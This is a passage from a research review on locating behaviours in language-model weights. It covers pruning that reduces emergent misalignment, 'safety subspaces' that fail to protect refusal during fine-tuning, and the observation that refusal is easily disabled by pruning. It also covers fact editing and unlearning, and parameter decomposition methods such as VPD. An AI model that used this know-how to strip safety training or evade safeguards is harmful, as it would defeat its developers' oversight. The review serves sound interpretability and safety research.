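The effect was large for two of the models and modest for the medical one, where random heads also helped a little. Coherence did not fall. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another, they recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference between prewritten answers.

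This is good evidence for shared components, but not yet for shared weight changes. A head's output depends on the outputs of earlier layers, so the decisive weight changes may be in those layers. The heads may also respond to fine-tuning in general, as many directions did in Khilar's backdoor study, so it would help to know which heads rank highest after harmless training. Haseeb and Tahir tested the medical model's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice and found that replacing them made almost no difference, but this doesn't show which heads would rank highest in that model. They also didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

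### Where the two main studies disagree

Orgad and colleagues found weights whose removal reduced broad misbehaviour but preserved the narrow skill. Nadaf found that most weight interventions had no effect, and that the activation projection worked but destroyed the narrow skill. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Orgad and colleagues | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before fine-tuning | During or after fine-tuning |
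| Object | Individual weights | An activation subspace, and weight directions |
| Selection | Contribution to bad advice | Mainly the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers |
| Models | Llama 8B, Qwen 14B and Qwen 32B | Qwen 14B |
| Broad misbehaviour | Judged answers to eight questions, off-topic answers only | Judged answers to 83 questions, or probabilities of prewritten answers |
| Narrow skill | Separate score from 0 to 10 | The same alignment score as for broad misbehaviour |

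The model and data are unlikely to explain the different results, since both studies include Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and use the same family of bad-advice data. Timing is a more likely explanation. Orgad and colleagues changed the starting point of fine-tuning, while Nadaf's failed edits tried to repair a model that had already learned the behaviour. Both results could be correct if a weight can help misalignment spread during training but is unnecessary for expressing it afterwards.

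Which weights are edited also matters. Nothing suggests that Nadaf's weight directions included the weights that B-TAP selects, and subtracting 0.3% of an update is a weak test of whether the other 99.7% contains something removable. These failures rule out at most one convenient way of turning an activation subspace into a weight edit. Concluding that misalignment cannot be removed from the weights after training would need much broader evidence.

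The disagreement over whether the narrow skill survives is harder to explain. Orgad and colleagues measured that skill separately, so their finding that it survived is more secure than Nadaf's finding that it was lost. Soligo and Turner also trained models that give bad medical advice without being broadly misaligned. Nadaf's projection therefore probably removed the narrow skill because it removed so much, not because the two behaviours are necessarily linked.

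The most direct test would be to apply B-TAP's pruning to Qwen 14B after fine-tuning instead of before, using the same weights, questions and judge. If broad misalignment persisted, the weights would matter mainly while the misalignment forms, as Nadaf's results suggest. If it fell as much as it does when pruning comes before fine-tuning, edits after training can work and Nadaf chose the wrong directions.

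A second experiment would be to prune the weights, fine-tune the model, and then measure how far its activations had moved into the persona subspace. Little movement would suggest that the pruned weights normally help fine-tuning reach that subspace, and that the two studies have found different parts of one mechanism. If the activations moved as far as usual but the answers stayed aligned, the pruned weights would have to act later, between the persona and the answer. Repeating the activation projection with the separate 0-to-10 score would measure the narrow skill on the same scale in both studies.

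Any of these tests should include longer training and prompts that resemble the training data. Nadaf cites another team's method that penalised misalignment features, which worked at first but failed during a second pass through the data. Nadaf's own edited model also moved back towards misaligned answers when the prompt contained a suitable trigger. A pruned model that looks aligned on eight plain questions could still have either weakness.

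## Safety training and stored facts: two behaviours that resisted localisation

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model for their own tasks, which can weaken its safety training even when the new data are harmless. Several defences try to prevent this by protecting a "safety subspace", a set of weight-space directions that supposedly carries the model's safe behaviour and little else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested directions chosen in the usual way and found that they mattered as much for useful learning as for safety. Earlier, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) reported that safety behaviour depends on sparse regions of the weights, but that freezing those regions during fine-tuning protects it only against minor changes. Similarly, knowing where a model seems to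 store a fact hardly helps researchers choose where to edit it.

### Building a candidate safety subspace

The usual method starts from the alignment update, which is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. Alignment teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to be safe, so Ponkshe and colleagues made a second, narrower update by fine-tuning the base model only on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a collection of answers labelled safe or unsafe.

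They split each update matrix into its singular-vector pieces and kept the output directions of the k strongest. If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, then

P = UUᵀ

projects onto the candidate subspace. For a later fine-tuning update Δ, PΔ is the part inside the subspace and Δ − PΔ is the part outside it. Adding only PΔ to the aligned model keeps what fine-tuning changed within the subspace, and adding only Δ − PΔ removes it.

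The team used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 20,000 maths problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini rate answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. One control used k directions drawn at random from the same alignment update, and another used directions from a random matrix.

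### Keeping the subspace and removing it

The first measurement was the share of an update's squared length that lies inside the subspace, ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖². This share rose in proportion to the number of directions in the subspace. It was about the same for useful and harmful updates, and about the same for the candidate subspace and both controls, so neither kind of training was concentrated in the supposed safety directions.

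The directions differed in how much they affected behaviour. The table shows the results for three of the models when the team kept only a quarter of the alignment update's directions, either the strongest or a random selection.

| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Whole update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths | 47% | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
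| Llama 2 7B, maths | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 74% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

In the smallest of these models, the strongest quarter kept 43% of the gain in maths and 46% of the added harmfulness, about twice as much of each as the random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions. A developer therefore can't use the directions to target safety selectively. Removing them from an update should remove similar shares of the useful and the harmful learning, and the developer could get much the same result by shrinking the whole update or training for less time.

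The two larger models fit this account less well. In Qwen 7B, the strongest quarter of the directions kept about a third of the added harmfulness and none of the gain in maths, which looks selective. But the full maths gain was only seven points, and a random half of the directions also kept more of the harmfulness than of the maths gain.

Removing the subspace is closer to what a defence would do. To test it, the team mixed harmful answers into the maths data, at 20% of the total, and projected the subspace out of the resulting update. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the strongest directions reduced maths accuracy more than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so targeting the supposed safety directions was worse than choosing at random. These results come from the paper's plots. The accompanying tables have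 captions and trends that match keeping the subspace instead.

A safety subspace might still exist somewhere else, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. For each update, they took the fewest output directions that held a set share of its squared length. If Q and R contain the directions for two updates, the overlap is

‖QᵀR‖² / min(k_Q, k_R),

where k_Q and k_R are the numbers of directions. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. If harmful training undid alignment along shared safety directions, those two updates should overlap most. They did not do so in any layer of any model. Maths training and harmful training overlapped more, and for the models trained only on safe answers, the closest pair was maths training and safety training.

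The result was the same for a small Llama model that the team had made safer with preference optimisation. They also tested ten layers of Qwen 1.5B individually, and none separated safety from maths. In the two Qwen models they checked, general knowledge scores stayed steady and refusals of harmless requests stayed rare, so neither a general loss of ability nor excessive refusal can explain the findings.

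### What these tests could miss

This is strong evidence against one way of building a safety subspace, but weaker evidence that none exists. The alignment update includes everything the developer taught the model after pretraining, so its strongest directions would probably be general ones even if safety had a small subspace of its own. The update from training on safe answers should isolate safety better, but that training lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's alignment had lowered it to 1.74.

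The projection also depends only on the directions an update writes to, not on the inputs that activate it. Suppose maths training adds (a·x)u to a layer's output for input x, and harmful training adds (b·x)u, where a and b are perpendicular. Both write along u, so their overlap is 1 and projecting out u removes both. Projecting b out of the inputs would remove only the harmful part.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an input-side defence. It uses activations collected on harmful prompts to build a projection Π, then replaces each update ΔW with ΔWΠ so that the update does not change the matrix's output on those prompts. This guarantee holds only while the matrix receives the same inputs, and fine-tuning earlier layers can change those inputs. Ponkshe and colleagues did not test this construction.

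Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on 5,000 maths prompts with activations on two sets of harmful prompts of the same size. The activations from all three sets overlapped more than chance would predict, and those from the two harmful sets did not always overlap most with each other. A projection that blocks the main input directions of harmful prompts may therefore also block some of what a model needs to learn maths. They accept that a single activation direction can control refusal in a particular model, but dispute the assumption that such directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives fine-tuning.

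### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Research on facts began with a more encouraging result. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The third repeats the noise but restores one activation to its value from the first run. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more that activation contributes to recalling the fact.

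Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at this position came from MLP layers. Restoring their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues then built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), that treats an MLP matrix W as a lookup table. A vector k representing the subject goes in, and Wk, representing what the model knows about it, comes out. To make k return a new value v, ROME sets

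W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the inputs that W normally receives and helps limit the change to other facts. On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, ROME could insert a fact into a layer that didn't hold it before, and a successful edit wouldn't confirm that tracing had found where the fact was originally stored.

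### Edits that work in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing individual facts shows where to edit them. If it does, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to rewrite there. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already completed correctly. At nine layers, they measured both the tracing effect and how well ROME could replace the fact with a false one.

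At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those figures leave little variation for tracing to explain. Average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at that one layer. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are a fairer test. They tried four more kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and three more editing methods. Across all combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly when fine-tuning forced the model to give the right answer despite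 noise on the subject. This task copies the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

Their explanation is that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing identifies which activations carry the fact during a run, but it does not necessarily show where an edit would have the desired effect.

Later work has made the traced location look less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to the early and middle MLP layers, but the best layers for each did not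 match exactly, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by measuring how well the edits worked. Even then, edits with longer answers failed much more often than in left-to-right models, because the edit had not been optimised for partly completed answers. Including these in the optimisation restored much of the performance.

A successful edit can also change less than it appears to. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME was reliable on the edited statement in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B but scored much lower on tests of symmetry and synonyms. The edit had mostly changed a link between particular words.

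### Planting facts in known weights

Causal tracing might be a poor way to find facts. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose in advance where the facts would be stored. They trained a model on answers about fictional authors, then taught it more of these answers while updating only a random 10% of its value vectors, which MLP layers combine to produce their output. They then tried to make it forget the later answers by updating either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

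Knowing the right location made no clear difference. With one common method on Llama-3.1-8B, the score for forgetting the target while keeping the rest was 0.619 when updating the correct vectors and 0.625 when updating random ones. None of the differences across two models and four methods was statistically significant (all p > 0.3), though five repetitions could be too few to detect a small advantage. A further test measured how well updating the vectors could reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. Updating the wrong vectors worked about as well as updating the right ones.

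Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts in known parts of the model Qwen2.5-7B. Their score almost perfectly identified the part that stored each fact, with an AUROC of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that part was the better place to remove the fact in only 17 of 36 cases. Updating a LoRA adapter was better in 35 of the 36, largely regardless of where the fact was stored.

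The best weights to update also depended on the unlearning method. When Qian and colleagues selected weights for two closely related methods, the Jaccard overlap between the selections was only about 0.143. They propose ranking groups of weights by the predicted effect of the actual unlearning step, minus the predicted damage to other abilities. With one of these methods, on a set of questions about fictional authors, this ranking scored 0.033 higher than selection by storage location but only 0.005 higher than random selection. The comparison combined results from separate evaluations, so it is a rough guide, but random selection did surprisingly well.

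Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They planted invented people's personal details in randomly chosen individual weights of two OLMo models, then tested three existing unlearning methods. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method's changes picked out the correct weights with a score of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. A version that could change only the correct weights unsurprisingly scored higher, at 0.915.

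Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the models on other personal details and prompted them repeatedly for the forgotten ones. The version given the location leaked the fewest email addresses, though for phone and driving licence numbers the best ordinary method resisted the attack equally well. This suggests that location can matter for lasting removal. However, that version used a different training objective from the best ordinary method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of location. Applying the same objective to a random set of weights would have been a better control.

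Better ways of locating facts may also help. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing tends to pick out the parts of a model that turn a known fact into an answer, because those parts affect the output most directly. Changing them can leave the fact available by another route. They instead looked for the layers that first add the fact to the model's activations. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly.

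They then changed the sports of selected athletes and retrained the models on half of the original facts. Up to 63% of the other half returned when causal tracing had guided the edits, and about 20% when the edits had targeted the lookup layers. Retraining gave a useful comparison only in this editing task, because the facts in the others were either too easy or too hard to relearn. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) also had some success in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, where they identified individual vectors that encoded concepts. They found that removing these vectors removed the associated knowledge and made attacks less effective.

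### How these failures fit with the successes

Besides finding the harmful-answer weights, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal by pruning, and needed to prune fewer layers to do it. Their results therefore do not show that producing harmful content has a location and refusing it does not. Removing refusal is easy, and Ponkshe and colleagues studied the harder problem of preserving it. An editor can remove a behaviour by breaking something it depends on, but a defence that preserves refusal during fine-tuning has to block every change that could get around it, including changes to weights that had no part in refusal before.

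The two teams also searched for different things. Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights and left out those needed for ordinary tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much alignment had changed them, without leaving out those needed for ordinary tasks. Both results can be true of the same model, because a sparse set of weights need not lie along a few strong directions.

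Some defences try to separate safety from usefulness. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) discusses methods that remove the part of a safety subspace shared with a subspace for useful tasks. It proposes a finer division, rewriting the weights in a new basis and protecting individual coefficients. Applying the tests of Ponkshe and colleagues to both approaches would show whether the problem is subspaces in general or how Ponkshe and colleagues chose theirs.

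Removing a behaviour so that it stays removed after later training is harder than removing it at one moment. The pruning by Orgad and colleagues would also fail this stricter requirement, since brief retraining undid much of its effect. The stricter requirement cannot explain the results on facts, because Hase and colleagues found the mismatch between location and editing without any retraining.

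For facts, it matters more whether the aim is to override information or to remove it. An edit can override a fact from a layer that never stored it, so where a fact is stored need not predict whether an edit works at first. Location should matter more when the test is whether the old fact can return, as the retraining results of Guo and colleagues and of Boglioni and colleagues suggest. Extending the experiment by Lee and colleagues could test this directly. After unlearning with either the correct vectors or random ones, researchers could retrain each model on some of the forgotten facts and compare how many of the others came back.

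Until someone finds a reliable predictor, researchers have to try an edit to learn whether they chose a good location. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports the same difficulty for models acting as agents. Across five model families, none of the low-compute measurements tested beforehand predicted whether localised editing would work better than imitation training, and the outcome could differ even between random seeds of the same model.

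## A small language model split into simple weight components

The studies described so far began with a behaviour, such as refusal or a planted backdoor, and then searched for the weights behind it. Parameter decomposition first splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces, and researchers then investigate what each piece does. If this worked well, someone who wanted to change a behaviour could look up the relevant pieces instead of trying one edit after another.

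Choosing the units is difficult. Neurons and attention heads are the obvious choices, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one computation may involve several heads. The most popular alternatives split the activations. A transcoder, for example, is a wide substitute network trained to imitate an MLP block with only a few of its own units active at a time. But a transcoder has its own weights, so understanding it doesn't directly show which of the original model's weights to change.

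### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of component vectors of the same length. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, one component could contain all of those weights. Removing that component should change the model's output only on inputs that require the fact.

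For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It adds up the k components with the highest scores and trains that sum to reproduce the network's output. Further penalties keep the sum of all components close to the original weights and favour low-rank components. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. However, every component took up as much memory as the whole network, the results depended on choosing the right k in advance, and gradient scores are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

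In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation the approach needs by splitting each matrix separately into rank-one pieces. They replaced the gradient scores with small trained networks that predict how much of each piece one can remove on a given input, and checked the predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces. This version worked on all the earlier toy networks and two harder ones, but they did not try it on a language model.

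Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues took that step in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026). Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the removals that do the most damage.

### What VPD requires of the pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term has an input direction v and an output direction u, like the singular-vector pieces described earlier. Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another and depend only on the matrix, whereas VPD's pieces can overlap, can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns, and are shaped by their effect on the model's final output. Training pushes them towards four requirements.

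The pieces plus a remainder, Δ, always add up exactly to the original weights. A penalty keeps Δ small, and VPD always treats it as unneeded.

Each input should need only a few pieces. A separate network takes in the model's activations and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay, while removing any part of a piece with an importance of 0 should leave the output unchanged. Another penalty pushes these values towards zero.

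Any set of pieces that includes the needed ones must be enough to reproduce the output. To enforce this, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can take any value from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 may have any strength between nothing and full. VPD then penalises any difference between the outputs of the masked and original models.

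This test is stricter than removing all the unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece raises a token's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a simple test would classify both as unneeded. VPD has to count both as needed, because removing only one changes the score by 5. The stricter test also excludes decompositions that are lookup tables of the training data, with a separate piece for every training input and one more piece to make the sum come out right. These pieces would interfere with one another whenever several were present.

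Finally, each piece should be simple. A rank-one matrix is simple in one sense, but it can still serve two unrelated functions, for example one when the input points along v and another when it points the opposite way. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than how often a piece is needed. A piece needed on half of all tokens receives a larger penalty than two pieces needed on a quarter each, which favours splitting it during training. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this penalty largely by trial and error, and say they lack a general measure of simplicity.

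### Why random removal is not enough

No one can test every combination of removals. Random sampling is quick, but it measures typical damage and can miss the worst case. For example, 100 supposedly unneeded pieces might include 50 that each raise a token's score by 0.1 and 50 that each lower it by 0.1. Their effects cancel when all are present. Scaling each piece by a random amount typically shifts the score by about 0.3, but keeping only the 50 that raise the score shifts it by 5.

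VPD therefore uses both random and adversarial removal. For adversarial removal, it adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to make the masked model's output differ as much as possible from the original's. Training then changes the pieces and their importances to reduce that difference. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without adversarial removal, an adversarial search could find removals that did much more damage than random ones.

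The same example shows how an adversarial test can be too strict. A network may contain many small interfering effects that are harmless in normal use, and a search tuned to a single input could make them all add up. In their evaluations, the team therefore made the search use the same values of r for a whole batch of inputs, so that it had to find faults common to many of them. They have not settled how robust a decomposition needs to be.

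### Splitting a four-layer model

The team trained a language model with 67 million weights and four layers on the Pile, a large collection of text. They used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those weights. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000. Processing a token required 205 of these on average, or 2.1%.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduced the model. The last column gives the share of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

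| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 makes the correct token about 21% less probable on average. Because loss falls slowly late in training, the needed pieces alone perform like a model that has had an eighth of the training. The pieces also held up only against a fairly weak adversarial search. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25.3, so some combination of supposedly unneeded pieces can still severely disrupt the output.

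Many of the pieces were nevertheless easy to interpret. One is active on words such as "there" and "it" when a form of "to be" is likely to follow, and another is active on conjunctions. To test interpretability, the team showed a judge model several passages on which a piece was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Once the team ignored importances below 0.1, the judge did about as well with VPD's pieces as with the units of ordinary transcoders.

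Some pieces also span several attention heads, the usual units of analysis. In the second layer, one pair of pieces makes tokens attend to the text just before them, and both have sizeable weights in several of the layer's six heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. Researchers searching head by head would probably have attributed this behaviour to only the head where it is strongest.

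More worryingly, separate runs of VPD produced rather different pieces. When the team matched each piece with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained pieces but far from agreement. The u and v vectors matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5, while ordinary transcoders reached 0.81 on a comparable measure. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a claim that a certain piece carries a behaviour is true relative to one decomposition, and another run might divide the behaviour differently.

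### Comparison with transcoders

When the team replaced all four MLP blocks at once, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with a similar number of active parts. That comparison favoured VPD because it is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to match the output of each block. After the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD no longer did better. One set of transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

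These transcoders worked well only on the kind of activations they were trained on, either clean activations from the original model or activations containing errors from earlier replacements. Those trained on clean activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations with errors. Those trained on activations with errors did badly on clean ones, which suggests that they had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating the blocks. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 across all settings.

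The number of pieces VPD used also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across an eightfold range of capacity, whereas transcoders used almost all the units available, often by splitting one unit's role among several narrower ones.

### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues next looked for the pieces behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", their model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They kept the decomposition fixed and searched for a small set of pieces with which the model would still predict "her". In a simple search, they removed all the other pieces at once. In an adversarial search, they required the prediction to hold under both random and adversarial removals of the other pieces.

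The simple search found six pieces, which form two pathways. One carries information about the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost" through the last layer's attention. The other responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. This account is partly right, since removing the last piece of the first pathway from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

The model gave "her" a probability of 0.895 with only these six pieces, much higher than in the full model. But when an adversarial search could choose which of the other pieces to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her" but do little to suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. The adversarial search ended with 150 pieces, in which the same two pathways were the most prominent. That set was still incomplete, because its probability for "her" dropped to 0.443 under attack.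 The team also traced only the strongest connections within it.

The sizes of the two sets are not strictly comparable, because the penalty on size was about 11 times stronger in the search that found six pieces. The gap was still large in a second case, where the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v" and the penalty was only twice as strong. There, the simple search found 14 pieces and the adversarial one found 158.

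The bracket case also shows that testing only an isolated subnetwork can make a layer the full model relies on look irrelevant. The full model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547, which fell to 0.015 when the team removed the second layer's attention output pieces. When the team kept only the 158 pieces and removed the same attention pieces from that set, the probability stayed at about 1.000.

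### What this means for pruning studies

Much research on subnetworks resembles the simple search. Researchers learn which parts of a network to keep, remove the rest all at once, and check that the remainder still does the task. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the results probably misdescribe the models in many cases. The subnetwork looks simple because the test doesn't show what the discarded parts were doing. It may even outperform the full model, as their own small sets often did, because removing the other parts also removes everything that favoured other answers.

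That seems a fair objection to treating a small subnetwork as a full account of a prediction. It is less clear that the adversarial set is the right size, because the search can use combinations of removals that would never occur in practice, and VPD's own decomposition fails under a longer search. A small set can also usefully summarise the main pathway, provided no one mistakes it for the whole computation.

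The criticism applies less to studies that claim only that certain weights are necessary for a behaviour. Orgad and colleagues, for example, pruned the weights for harmful answers and left the rest of the model running. In the bracket case, removing pieces from the full model was the test that gave the right answer.

Removing a small set of weights may prevent harmful answers even if many more weights help produce them, so the size of the pruned set is limited evidence of how many are involved. Cancelling effects can also make a removal test misleading. If two weights normally offset each other, removing one leaves an imbalance that may disrupt a behaviour to which the intact pair contributed nothing. Removing random weights as a control is unlikely to reveal this. A stricter control would be to search the rest of the model for other, equally small sets whose removal disrupts the behaviour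 as much. Finding many of them would show that the original set was only one of several places where the behaviour can be disrupted.

### Editing the pieces by hand

Researchers who know what activates a piece and what it outputs should be able to change its effect deliberately. VPD found several pieces in the third layer's MLP that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues replaced one piece's output direction u with the direction for the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The model could not just learn to write "o" after every colon, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

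The edit worked, but it also slightly changed predictions elsewhere. The team compared these side effects with those of LoRA fine-tuning on the same matrix, both on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and on all other text. For a similar effect, LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The team had also picked this task because the pieces for it were unusually specific. The experiment is therefore good evidence that they had understood the piece, but weak evidence that hand editing is a better tool than fine-tuning.

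In August 2026, a member of the team tried a more restricted edit on the same model, in which fine-tuning could change only the strength of existing pieces. The aim was to destroy the model's German and preserve its English. A ranking selected 16 pieces, but most of their labels described foreign languages in general, and only one mentioned German alone. Changing that piece's strength, a single number, reduced German predictions to chance with little damage to English. This took about four tokens of German text, whereas LoRA needed 32. The comparison favours the new method, because the decomposition and its labels had already used German text.

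The training penalty protected only English, yet adjusting the one piece also left the model's French and Spanish almost unchanged, while LoRA often ruined them. The model's Italian did get worse, and the piece turned out to be active on Italian too, so its label had been incomplete.

### Models trained to have few weights

Researchers can also build simple parts into a model during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

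On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

The team found these circuits by learning which parts to keep and holding the rest at their average activations, so the adversarial criticism applies to them. But other evidence supports the circuits. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged performance on its task, and one circuit predicted an unexpected failure. That circuit tracks nested lists by averaging a signal from open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did fail on long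 lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that misdescribed the model would be unlikely to predict this.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they altered the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other kind of mark, though a second test showed a weaker effect.

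Most single weights are hard to describe briefly, even in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model propose a rule for when each weight matters, for example near verbs of speech. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. A rule passed if this preserved at least 75% of the weight's effect, and if keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply preserved at most 25%. On new text, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. So although B-TAP and similar methods can find weights that matter in an ordinary model, researchers will rarely be able to say what each one does.

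### What scaling up would require

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is about 120 times smaller than the Llama model in which Orgad and colleagues pruned harmful-answer weights. Much of the compute VPD needs goes to the network that predicts importance. That network's published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the decomposed model has. By a standard estimate, training the network took about twice as much compute as training the model, not counting the extra passes for random and adversarial removals. Bushnaq's team expects larger models to need a larger importance network, and deeper ones to need more adversarial steps. Learning rates and penalties usually need retuning for each model.

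Other researchers have had trouble applying the method. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used VPD on one matrix of GPT-2 Small. With VPD's original training objective, the decomposition never reproduced the model well enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they had to train it to match the matrix's outputs instead. More tuning might have helped, but needing it would also be an obstacle to wider use.

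Yan and colleagues' own method approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices with few nonzero entries, so that each piece links a few inputs to a few outputs. It needs no importance network. On single matrices, in models of up to 27 billion weights, it matched the accuracy of trained alternatives while using less than 1% as much data. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, errors built up and the loss reached 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, about the same as for a model trained to be sparse from the start. However, they tested their circuits only by setting the other pieces to average values or zero, so those circuits may be small for the same reason as the six-piece set for "her".

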